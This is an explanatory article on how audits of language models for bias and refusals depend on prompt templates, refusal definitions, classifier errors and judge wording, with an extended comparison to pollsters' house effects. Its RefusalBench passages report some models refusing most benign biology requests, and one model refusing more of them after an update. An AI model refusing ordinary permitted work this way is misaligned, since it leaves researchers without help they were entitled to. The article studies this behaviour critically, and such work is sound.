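The styles may measure different things, since a model can pick natural-sounding wording without endorsing the claim. When the researchers required both a choice and an explanation, the two conflicted in 34.2% of responses. In nearly all of these, the model chose the stereotyped option but didn't endorse the stereotype in its explanation. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose "man" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology, then called the sentence an inaccurate stereotype.

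### The same 200 answers, spread differently

Auditors have limited budgets, so the researchers also asked how best to use 200 responses per model. They compared three designs by drawing samples from the responses they already had:

- One template for all 200 statements.
- A random spread of 200 combinations of template and statement.
- A stratified spread, which covers every condition with 11 or 12 statements and uses one template for each condition.

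They drew 10,000 samples for each design and compared the scores with a reference, the average over all 200 statements and 360 templates. The templates come from the 18 conditions in which a model's choice was clear enough to count.

| | One template | Random spread | Stratified spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in points | 10.63 | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 20.6% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
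| Mean difference between two such audits, in points | 14.36 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| Pairs that two such audits order differently | 26.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |

An auditor who used one template would, on average, put almost six of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. An auditor who spread the same number of responses randomly across templates would get between one and two wrong.

Using many templates helps because a single template's phrasing affects every answer in the audit, for example by making models choose the stereotyped option more often. Asking about 200 statements averages out the error from the choice of statements, but not the error from the choice of template. With many templates, some push scores up and others push them down, so much of the error cancels. When the researchers kept the budget at 200 responses and spread them over 4 conditions, the mean error fell to 6.28 points. It fell to 3.80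 with 9 conditions and 1.85 with all 18.

The error from a single template can also be much larger than the average. Across the middle 95% of one-template samples, it ranged from 3.6 to 51.3 points. A small pilot suggests one way this can happen. The researchers picked five statements for which the format seemed to matter and gave them to three models. The models rejected the stereotype all 15 times when asked directly whether they agreed, but picked the stereotyped option 14 times when they had to choose between two people in a scenario.

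Stratification improved the scores only slightly and made the order slightly worse. With 200 random draws, most conditions already get roughly their fair share. The random spread also uses about 150 different templates on average, compared with 18 for the stratified one, which may be why the random spread did better on order.

The reference is the average of the study's own conditions, not a truth about the models. Both broad designs draw on those same conditions, so they were bound to come close to it. The experiment doesn't test whether these designs would predict a model's behaviour under conditions the researchers hadn't thought of.

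In the published scores, the ranking depends heavily on the choice of conditions. GPT-OSS 20B is the least biased model under all five equivalent wordings but the most biased in the reference, where it picked the stereotyped option 26.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fourth in the combined ranking for the five wordings but is the least biased in the reference, at 3.6%. Half of the 28 model pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings, so Kendall's tau is zero. Some of this difference may come from the answer format, because the wording experiment also required a one-sentence explanation. Still, an auditor who found a stable order across five paraphrases could easily have concluded that the ranking was robust.

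### Taking templates from real requests

*BiAxisBias* uses conditions its researchers chose. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from users' real requests for writing assistance. The researchers collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five datasets of conversations between users and language models. Removing prompts that were not in English or were clearly about something else, such as programming, left 408,100. GPT-4 classified 32,100 of these as politically relevant, and 8,700 of those as requests for help with writing.

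Four graduate students then turned the requests into templates by replacing the topic with a blank. They kept misspellings and odd formatting, so one template reads "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. They also removed words that took a side, because the researchers wanted to control stance separately. More than half of the templates needed larger edits like this. This produced 5,362 templates, 3,916 of them unique.

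The 212 issues, such as the legalisation of marijuana, came from the same data. A clustering program grouped similar prompts, and the researchers drew the issues from the groups. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which brings the full set to 2.49 million prompts. Other auditors can reuse the templates with their own issues, as Bruinsma and colleagues did for the Swedish election.

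Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates and asked most of their models every question five times, which was far more than they needed. They measured how much the mix of supportive, neutral and opposed answers on an issue changed with fewer templates, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Using 250 templates changed the mix by 0.001 on average, while models of different sizes from the same family differed by about 0.003. Using one answer per prompt instead of five made almost no difference.

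They therefore recommend about 250 templates with one answer each, at a twentieth of the cost. They also recommend a temperature of zero, which conflicts with Miller's advice. Their comparison of one answer with five used a temperature of 1, so it supports asking once but doesn't show that a temperature of zero is harmless.

Extra templates make the score for each issue more precise, but they don't add issues. The researchers had suitable polling data to compare models with American voters on only 20 of the 212 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. The researchers caution that these 20 issues may not be representative. Even if they did represent American politics as a whole, the share of 17 out of 20 would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, however many templates the researchers used.

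Even a template taken from a real request can produce an unnatural prompt once someone fills in the blank. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic*, compared templates with prompts that a language model had written using real requests as examples. Both sets covered three policy issues and three international conflicts, and included requests for information and opinions as well as writing assistance. Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. They ranked the model-written prompts almost as high as real ones, and the templates below both.

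On neutral prompts, the two methods' measurements of GPT 5.4 mini's lean also differed by an average of 0.42 points on a scale from −2 to +2, with the largest gaps on climate change and the war in Ukraine. When neutral prompts requested information about climate change, the measured lean towards urgent action was 1.63 with templates and 0.39 with model-written prompts. Chalkidis blames the phrase used to fill the template's blank, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to assume that a response is needed. Adding more templates wouldn't cancel this error, because they would all contain a similar phrase.

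### Weighting by actual use

When an auditor combines results from several kinds of prompt, the overall score depends on how much weight each kind gets. Suppose two models help write essays and social media posts, and the auditor measures how often each model's text is one-sided.

| | Essays | Posts | Equal weights | 90% essays, 10% posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 40% | 25% | 13% |
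| Model Q | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

P is more one-sided with equal weights, but Q is more one-sided if nine in ten users want essays, even though the models' answers don't change.

Weighting by use is better for an auditor who wants to describe what people typically see, but auditors rarely know what people ask. The public chat logs come partly from websites that offered free access to models or let visitors compare them, and their users may differ from the hundreds of millions who use commercial apps. Logs also go out of date. Chalkidis found only four prompts about the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, because the logs were older than the conflict. Coverage of the other topics was also uneven, and Chalkidis doesn't treat the logs as representative of real traffic.

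Even *IssueBench*, which took its templates from real requests, doesn't weight them by how often people used them. Röttger and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates before drawing their 1,000 templates. This added variety, but a common phrasing counts no more than an unusual one, such as a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap". The test also covers only requests for help with writing, which made up about a quarter of the political requests in the logs.

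Equal weighting needs no usage data and gives rare requests a noticeable share of the score. This can be an advantage, because a rare request, such as asking whom to vote for, may matter more than a common one. But the result depends on how the auditor divides up the conditions. In the *BiAxisBias* reference, 15 of the 18 conditions change the role, the tone or the person to whom the prompt attributes the statement, and only three change the task. Splitting the tasks more finely would have given them more weight.

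Weights also affect precision. If an auditor asks 50 questions about essays and 50 about posts and then gives essays 90% of the weight, the 100 questions give only about as much precision as 61 equally weighted ones. An auditor who knows the weights in advance can avoid most of this loss by asking about 90 essay questions and 10 about posts. One who doesn't should publish a separate score for each kind of prompt, so that a school can give more weight to essays and a campaign more to posts.

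## Classifying answers as refusals or bias

Two auditors can publish different refusal rates for identical answers because they define a refusal differently or because their classifiers make different mistakes.

### What counts as a refusal

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle requests from biology researchers, sort answers into five grades:

- Compliance: the model does the task without hedging.
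- Partial compliance: it does the task but leaves out substantial parts and adds caveats.
- Indirect refusal: it deflects, or does a narrower or different task.
- Direct refusal: it openly declines.
- Non-response: the answer is off topic, cut off or empty for reasons other than safety policy.

On this scale, the neutral summary that the invented institute counted as a refusal is an indirect one.

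Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models decline harmful requests. They note that answers sometimes contain a refusal but still provide the content, or contain an offer to help but don't provide it. They therefore label each answer by what it provides. A keyword rule that searches for "I can't help with" labels answers by whether they contain a stated refusal, so the two methods will disagree about these answers even if each applies its own definition correctly.

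Sometimes the provider's safety filter blocks the exchange, so the user gets no answer from the model. This happened to 2% of the requests in the same study. An auditor can count a blocked request as a refusal, as missing data or as a technical failure. Counting it as a refusal makes sense if the audit is meant to describe users' experience, because a blocked user gets no help, but it makes less sense if the audit is meant to describe the model, since the filter may be a separate system.

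How an evaluator counts requests blocked by a filter can move a model from the top of a ranking to the bottom. *RefusalBench* includes 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, each sent five times. All four Claude models refused all 75 times, which tied them for first place with three other models. All of Claude's refusals came from a filter, and Weidener and colleagues counted them. Counting only refusals written by the model would have given the Claude models 0% and put them last. Dropping blocked requests as missing data would have left no results for them.

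### How the definition changes the order

The main part of *RefusalBench* has 141 requests for help with protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one task with increasingly sensitive proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. ("Dual-use" means that the same knowledge could serve research or cause harm.) The researchers sent every request five times to each of 19 models and had a panel of language models label the answers.

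The paper defines its headline refusal rate as direct refusals plus non-responses in the methods section, but as direct plus indirect refusals in the results section. The two definitions give similar rates over all the answers, 30.4% and 30.2%. Counting everything short of full compliance raises the rate to about 47% but barely changes the order of the models. Weidener and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.997 between the overall rankings with and without partial compliance.

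The order is less stable for the dual-use requests, which matter most for safety. The table, calculated from the published grades, shows five of the models under three definitions.

| Model | Direct + indirect | Direct + non-response | Direct + indirect + partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.1% | 31.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 9.0% | 81.3% |
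| MiniMax M2.7 | 14.0% | 16.1% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 36.2% |

Gemini refuses more often than MiniMax under the definition in the results section and less often under the one in the methods section. If partial compliance also counts as refusal, Gemini overtakes GPT-5.4 Mini and comes within 3 points of Grok. DeepSeek R1 rises from last of the 19 models to eleventh. Across all 19, the rankings in the first and third columns correlate at about 0.9, so some models move much further than the 0.997 for the overall rankings suggests.

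How to classify partial compliance depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a request is dangerous, partial help may still give the user most of what they wanted, so a safety auditor would have good reason to count it as help. If the request is harmless, the missing parts make the answer less useful, and an auditor studying excessive caution might count it as a refusal.

Models also give partial help for reasons unrelated to caution. Nine of the models seldom refused dual-use requests but often answered them in part. The judges attributed 32.4% of these 540 partial answers to safety concerns. An auditor who counted all of them as refusals would mix caution with other causes, such as a lack of ability or information.

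### Why refusal rate can misrank models

Weidener and colleagues argue that even a clearly defined refusal rate ranks models badly for safety, because it treats the refusal of a harmless request the same as the refusal of a dangerous one. They prefer Youden's J, which in their main analysis is

refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on benign requests.

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate, at 94.6%, but its J is only 0.04 because it also refused 91.5% of the benign requests. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by J, at 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of the dual-use requests and 3.0% of the benign ones.

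A model's refusal rate can also rise without the model improving. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% of all requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 90.9%. Both refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there. Most of the increase came from benign requests, where refusals rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

This is a convincing case against using the refusal rate as a safety score. The case for J is weaker, since J assumes that models ought to refuse the dual-use requests. Those requests have a legitimate research purpose, so a biologist might see many of the refusals as mistakes. When Weidener and colleagues recalculated J, replacing the dual-use requests with the 15 that any well-aligned model should refuse, Grok stayed first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from eighth to second and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from fifth to sixteenth. The ranking therefore depends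 heavily on which requests the auditor thinks deserve a refusal. J also gives equal weight to refusing too much and refusing too little, which not everyone would accept.

An auditor who wants to know how often models refuse biologists' requests can still use the plain refusal rate, which ranks the models correctly for that purpose as long as the classifier is accurate.

### Classifiers against human labels

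Auditors check a classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with those of people who have read the same answers. Quan, Hao and colleagues did this in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), using 200 answers that 32 models gave to biosecurity test requests. Two people independently labelled every answer and agreed on 90.5% of them. They settled the rest by discussion, which resulted in 94 refusals and 106 answers that complied.

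The researchers then tried three classifiers: a keyword rule that looks for any of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot"; GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples; and a small model trained on human labels for SORRY-Bench, an existing test of refusals. The last column of the table shows the refusal rate that each classifier would report for this sample, calculated from the other figures. The people who judged this sample put the correct rate at 47%.

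| Classifier | Refusals it found | Compliant answers it labelled correctly | Overall accuracy | Refusal rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 56.4% | 96.2% | 77.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 98.1% | 94.0% | 43.0% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 92.6% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

The keyword rule missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones that contained none of its phrases. An auditor relying on it would have understated the refusal rate by more than 18 percentage points.

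GPT-4o was the most accurate classifier, but the SORRY-Bench judge came slightly closer to the correct refusal rate because its errors partly cancelled out. It missed 7 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 compliant answers. How far such errors cancel out depends on the mix of refusals and compliant answers. If a model never refused, a judge with the same error rates would flag 12.3% of its answers as refusals, whereas GPT-4o would flag 1.9%. A classifier can therefore give a good average for a group of models and still be wrong about those that refuse very rarely or very often.

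Keyword rules did better in another comparison. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Three of the researchers labelled each answer. A keyword rule matched their labels on 90.0% of the answers, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 96.3%.

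Both figures cover only the 401 answers on which all three people agreed, so they leave out the hardest cases. On the full set, WildGuard matched the majority's label 89.5% of the time, which implies that it matched the majority on only about a third of the contested answers. In one of these, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked. In another, the model said it couldn't give specific advice on bed bugs but offered general information. WildGuard labelled both as refusals. Joad and colleagues treat such cases as ambiguous rather than as classifier errors, which seems fair, as the people couldn't agree on them either. WildGuard agreed with one of the three people on 94.9% of the answers and with another on only 88.0%, so its apparent accuracy depends partly on whose definition of refusal the auditor adopts.

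### Why accuracy depends on how a model declines

In the biosecurity sample, the keyword rule was 16.5 points less accurate than GPT-4o. On XSTest, it was only 6.3 points behind WildGuard. The two comparisons used different requests, models and phrase lists, and XSTest's figures exclude the contested answers. A keyword rule's performance also depends on how the models it labels refuse. It easily detects refusals from a model that always begins them with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", but will often miss those from a model that changes the subject, recommends a professional or explains why the topic is sensitive.

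Models differ in how they refuse. Weidener and colleagues found that the Claude models gave safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of their refusals, and think that these refusals came from a small set of standard texts. For dual-use requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused indirectly more often than directly (10.6% compared with 6.4%), while Grok 4.20 never refused indirectly. On 150 sampled items, a phrase-based classifier agreed with the researchers' panel of judges 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the classifier had missed.

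Language models used as judges classify indirect refusals better, but they can still misclassify one model's answers more often than others'. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The three main judges in *RefusalBench* gave three different labels to only 2.0% of the answers, and nearly all of these disputes were about the type of refusal. The judges were consistent with each other, but they could still have made the same mistakes, which a human expert's review of a tenth of the disputed answers wouldn't reveal.

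### The effect of unequal errors

The earlier formula for a judge's expected score also applies to refusal rates. The true positive rate is the classifier's sensitivity, the share of real refusals it labels as refusals. The false positive rate is one minus its specificity, the share of other answers it correctly labels as non-refusals.

Suppose models R and S both refuse 30% of requests. R uses stock phrases and the classifier catches 95% of its refusals. S tends to change the subject and the classifier catches only 60%. The false-alarm rate is 2% for both. The measured rates are

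- for R, 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 29.9%
- for S, 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 19.4%.

The classifier has created a 10.5-point gap between two models that refuse equally often. It could also reverse a real difference. If S actually refused 40% of requests, its measured rate would be 25.2%, still lower than R's.

Equal errors are much less harmful to a ranking. If the classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the formula would give every model the same straight-line relationship between true and measured rates. That line slopes upwards for any classifier that does better than chance, so the models would stay in the same order apart from sampling error, although the gaps between them would shrink. Unlike unequal errors, equal errors therefore don't create the model-by-auditor interaction described earlier.

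An auditor who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For S, this is (0.194 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.174 / 0.58, which is 30%. For R it is 0.279 / 0.93, also 30%.

The auditor has to use the classifier's error rates for each model separately. In this example, correcting both models with the average sensitivity from a mixed sample, 77.5%, gives 37.0% for R and 23.0% for S, which widens the false gap from 10.5 to 14 points.

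The auditor therefore needs a fairly large random sample of human-labelled answers from every model. If people label 100 of S's answers, they will find about 30 refusals, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points for the classifier's sensitivity and about 10 points for the corrected refusal rate. This is no better than using the human labels alone, which would give a margin of 9 points. For R, which needs the least correction, the same number of labels gives a margin of only 3.5 points. For S, the auditor would do better to find a classifier that recognises indirect refusals, or to have people label about 400 answers, which would halve the margin.

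Validation samples are often far too small to show how a classifier's errors differ between models. Quan and colleagues used 200 answers, or about six per model, of which around three are refusals. That is enough to show that keyword matching performs poorly overall, but not which models it underestimates. The researchers also simulated how the SORRY-Bench judge's errors would affect their final risk scores and found an effect of at most 1.5 points. But they estimated those errors from the same small sample, so the simulation is weak evidence about any difference between models.

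The correction can also give impossible results for models that rarely refuse. If the false-alarm rate is 2% and the observed refusal rate is 1%, the corrected rate is negative. Random variation in a small sample is enough to cause this. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, although people disagreed about roughly one answer in ten in both comparisons above. A corrected rate is accurate only relative to the instructions the labellers followed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that auditors at least report their judge's accuracy separately for each model, so that readers can see whether unequal errors could explain a gap.

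### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

When a language model classifies the answers, the wording of its instructions affects the labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured this effect by changing only the instructions. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same answers under 12 prompts. The score was the share of answers the judge labelled harmful. This differs from a refusal rate because an answer can comply with a request without containing anything harmful.

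Zhang wrote 12 prompts, three for each of four designs. The three prompts for each design were meant to be equivalent. Two designs told the judge to check the answer claim by claim, and the other two asked for a single overall verdict. In each pair, one design gave the judge the role of an expert and the other gave it no role. All 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a swing of 24.2 points. The average swing across the six models was 13.4 points. Most of it came from rewording, since the three supposedly equivalent versions of a design could differ by an average of 10.8 points. One set of versions gave consistently higher rates than the other two. In the designs that gave the judge a role, the version from that set called it a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another version called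 it a "senior AI safety evaluator". An auditor would have little reason to expect these descriptions to give different results.

The order of the models was much more stable than their scores. Kendall's tau between rankings averaged 0.89 across pairs of prompts. Six models make 15 pairs, so this is equivalent to slightly less than one pair of models switching order. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 was always the safest or tied for safest.

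The reversals were mostly in the middle of the table. Under one prompt, the judge found harmful content in 7.9% of GLM-5's answers and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Under another, the figures were 15.0% and 16.8%. Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests to see how often such reversals would occur. In 83.6% of the samples, at least two of the prompts produced opposite safety rankings for these two models. An auditor could therefore report one order with confidence when another auditor, using an equally reasonable prompt, would report the opposite.

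The harmful-response rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The judge found nothing harmful in the harassment category under any prompt. Zhang suggests that copyright answers are open to interpretation, since a model may, for example, paraphrase a protected text instead of copying it. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so this variation moved the overall score by about 10 points. The six models' average score moved by about 12 points between the prompts that gave the lowest and highest scores. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from copyright requests, and an auditor could reduce it considerably by reporting them separately or defining violations more precisely.

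The experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is the most accurate. The strictest prompt's results for DeepSeek V3 may be right, or they may count harmless answers as harmful. The judge was also one of the six models it assessed. Zhang tried other judge models, but that experiment doesn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompt, because the judge that found the most harm always received the set of prompt versions that had also produced the highest rates with Claude.

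Zhang suggests that benchmark developers publish the exact judge prompt and report the range of scores across several wordings. The range is a useful warning, but auditors shouldn't treat it as a margin of error. If all the prompts share a flawed definition of harm, the true rate could lie outside the range.

### Labels for bias

Classifiers that detect political or social bias are harder to check, because people disagree more about what counts as bias. To check its even-handedness test, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed most in their grades for Llama 4.

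Anthropic's staff then read the disputed answers. In some pairs, one answer was neutral and polite but didn't do what the user had asked; for example, it only acknowledged that the issue was complex. In others, both answers were helpful but one made a clearer and better-supported argument. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs as even-handed when Claude did not. Anthropic concludes that the graders may weigh parts of the same instructions differently, with Claude placing more emphasis on whether both sides receive equally substantial help.

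The first kind of dispute is about indirect refusals. An answer that only calls an issue complex is arguably a refusal, and if a model gives it to one side but not the other, Claude's stricter grade seems closer to what the test is meant to measure. The second kind is more a matter of degree. In both, GPT-5 was the more lenient grader, so a model that often gives such answers will score better with GPT-5 than with Claude. The graders' errors or standards therefore affect some models more than others, as in the example of R and S.

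Some of the difference may be technical. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to each possible verdict, while GPT-5 wrote its verdict. Anthropic says it couldn't set exactly the same confidence threshold for both. Human labels for the disputed pairs would help more than a third AI grader, especially if the labelers held a range of political views.

Changing the judge can reverse a finding about bias. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether medical advice from chatbots changes with the patient's race, gender or writing style. Three small models produced 29,256 answers to invented mental health questions. Three language models then judged, among other things, whether each answer advised the patient to seek medical care.

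One comparison involved questions written at the same reading level, some with attention to detail and some without. For answers from one of the chatbots, a judge called OLMo found that the less detailed questions received advice to seek care more often. A judge called Qwen found that they received it less often. Both differences were statistically significant, although both judges had labelled the same set of answers. (Neither race nor gender made a significant difference to this kind of advice.)

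A significance test checks whether a difference is too large to be due to chance in the sample. It assumes the labels are correct, so it can't detect when a judge reacts to something other than the advice. As with any house effect, collecting more answers wouldn't resolve the conflict.

The judges' overall agreement was poor. Liu and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

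(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.118 across the pairs of judges, far below the 0.60 that researchers often require of human coders. The judges were small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably agree more often.

The study also shows why high percentage agreement can mislead. Two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of the answers when asked whether the chatbot had recommended a lab test or a specialist, but their kappa was zero. Almost no answers contained such a recommendation, so the judges agreed mainly by saying no, and they said yes to different answers.

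The same thing can happen with refusals when a model rarely declines. If two classifiers each flag 2% of its answers but never the same ones, they will agree on 96% of the answers but on none of the refusals. An auditor who publishes only the 96% figure would make the labels look reliable. A more informative report would give the number of refusals each classifier flagged, how many they both flagged, and how many of those a human reader confirmed.

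## How pollsters' house effects are estimated

A polling firm's house effect is the combined result of all its methods, and statisticians can estimate its size without knowing which methods caused it.

### Where house effects come from

Firms interview people by phone, face to face or online, and each mode reaches a different mix of people. They then weight the answers, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, but they disagree about which characteristics to match. In 2016, educated voters in key US states were more likely to support Hillary Clinton, and many polls included too many college graduates without adjusting for it, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023). A firm that did adjust would have reported a smaller Clinton lead from the same interviews.

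Firms also have to guess who will vote. About 210 million Americans were registered in 2024, but only 152 million voted for president, according to FiftyPlusOne's *An updated generic ballot polling average for the election cycle* (2026). Some firms report results for all registered voters, and others only for those they consider likely to vote. In June 2026, Democrats led the race for the House of Representatives by 5 points among registered voters and 6 among likely voters. Part of that gap exists because the two figures describe different populations.

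House effects also come from how pollsters treat undecided voters, as in the Obama–McCain race. Australian pollsters have a similar problem with supporters of minor parties, whose votes usually end up with one of the two main parties. A firm can ask these voters for their second preference or, as Galaxy did in 2004, assume that their preferences will split as they did at the previous election.

Split-ballot experiments show that wording matters too. Silver Bulletin, a newsletter by the forecaster Nate Silver, averages polls on the House race. Some of these polls ask which party's candidate people plan to vote for, and others ask which party they want to control Congress.

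### Several margins from the same interviews

In 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four outside teams the raw data from a poll of 867 Florida voters and asked each to estimate the margin between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, lists their estimates alongside the newspaper's own.

| Team | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
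| Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| New York Times and Siena College | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Rothschild and Gelman | Trump +1 |

The teams all used the same interviews, so sampling error, wording and interview mode can't explain these differences. HuffPost attributed them to the teams' different calculations of who was likely to vote. Gelman names his own team's adjustment for party registration as another main reason for its result, because the sample contained more registered Democrats than expected. The teams made several choices at once, so the exercise can't show how much each choice contributed.

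Gelman also thinks the spread is smaller than it looks. The five margins have a standard deviation of about 2 points, or about 1 point on either candidate's share. The sampling margin of error on the lead in a poll this size is nearly 7 points.

Josh Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, used 1,718 responses to a national poll from October 2024 to calculate Kamala Harris's lead over Trump in several ways, making the pollster's choices one at a time (Clinton 2024, *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*).

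| Adjustment | Harris's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Demographics of the 2020 electorate | 9.0 |
| Demographics and party identification (Pew's figures) | 3.9 |
| Demographics and party identification (Gallup's figures) | 0.9 |
| Demographics and 2020 vote, assuming 5% new voters | 5.2 |
| Demographics and 2020 vote, assuming 15% new voters | 6.7 |

Pew found slightly more Democrats than Republicans in the country, and Gallup found slightly fewer. Weighting this poll by one estimate rather than the other changed the lead by 3 points. Giving more weight to people who said they were likely to vote changed it by at most 0.4 points, although a stricter likely-voter rule might have had a larger effect.

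### Jackman's pooling model

Jackman's model estimates house effects and changes in public opinion together. He applied it to the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls by five firms, with over 72,000 interviews in total. The polls measured the governing Coalition's "two-party preferred" share, which is its share of the vote against Labor after minor-party votes are assigned to one of the two.

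The poll results ranged from 42% to 54%, a wider range than that of the actual results in 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the poll results.

The first line of the model describes a single poll:

poll result = true support on that day + the firm's house effect + sampling error.

In symbols, for poll i by firm j on day t, this is

yᵢ = αₜ + δⱼ + εᵢ.

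Suppose true support is 51% and the firm's house effect is −3 points. Its polls will average 48%, and in a poll of 1,000 people, sampling error will typically move the result about 1.6 points up or down. The model calculates the size of this error from each poll's sample size. The house effect δ is not indexed by day because the model assumes it stays the same throughout the campaign. Jackman checked with the five firms that they hadn't changed their methods.

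The second line describes how opinion moves:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + a random daily change.

The model treats each day's support as the previous day's plus a change that averages zero. It estimates the typical size of this change from the polls, and Jackman capped the standard deviation at 1 point. Because the days are linked, a poll on Monday also provides information about Sunday and Tuesday, so the model can estimate support on all 114 days from only 66 polls.

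The last line sets the starting point, and says only that support on the first day was somewhere between 40% and 60%.

### Why the model needs a constraint

The polls can't determine these quantities on their own. Take any number c, add it to true support on every day and subtract it from every house effect:

(αₜ + c) + (δⱼ − c) = αₜ + δⱼ.

Adding a constant c to support on every day and subtracting c from every firm's house effect leaves the predicted poll results the same. A firm that averages 48% could have a house effect of −3 if support is 51%, or −1 if support is 49%. The part of the model that describes daily changes in support can't distinguish these cases, because adding c to every day doesn't alter the changes. Polls can therefore be used to estimate how far firms differ from each other, but not how far they all are from the truth.

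One solution is to require the house effects to sum to zero. This assumes that the firms' errors cancel out, so each estimate shows how a firm compares with the average firm. The other solution is to set true support on election day to the election result. Jackman did this with the Coalition's 52.74% of the two-party vote on 9 October 2004.

The table shows his anchored estimates, where a negative number means a firm understated Coalition support. The last column shows the same estimates shifted to sum to zero.

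| Firm | Anchored to the election | 95% interval | Summing to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.8 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −2.8 |

Both columns show the same gaps between firms but lead to different conclusions about individual firms. Without the election result, Newspoll would have looked perfectly neutral, and Galaxy, the most accurate of the five, would have seemed to favour the Coalition by 3 points. The Coalition's estimated support on election day would have been just under 50%, but it won comfortably. In a version written before the election, Jackman had assumed that the polls were right on average, but he concludes that the data don't support this assumption.

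The three telephone polls did best. Roy Morgan interviewed almost entirely face to face, and ANU/ninemsn ran its poll online. People chose for themselves whether to take the ANU/ninemsn poll, and that may have caused the error, rather than the use of the internet.

Anchoring house effects to the election result has drawbacks too. It can only be done after the election, and auditors of AI models have no equivalent result to use. This method also counts the whole gap between the final polls and the result as house effects, although some voters may have changed their minds at the last moment.

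Jackman suggested using the 2004 estimates to correct polls at the next election, but this works only while a firm keeps the same methods. In July 2015, a new operator took over Newspoll and used automated calls and online panels. Jackman and Mansillo, in *The Campaign that Wasn’t*, anchored a similar model to the results of the 2013 and 2016 elections. They estimated that the old Newspoll had understated Labor's first-preference vote by 1.9 points and that the new one overstated it by the same amount. A journalist reported that month that Labor had risen from 34% to 39% in Newspoll since mid-June. By these estimates, the change in methods accounts for 3.8 of those 5 points.

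### When the mix of firms changes

House effects can also make an average of several firms' polls move when opinion hasn't. Suppose a party's true support stays at 50%, firm A always reports 52%, firm B always reports 48%, and there is no sampling error. An aggregator averages the latest four polls.

| | Polls in the average | Plain average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 52, 52, 52, 48 | 51 | 50 |
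| Week 2 | 52, 48, 48, 48 | 49 | 50 |

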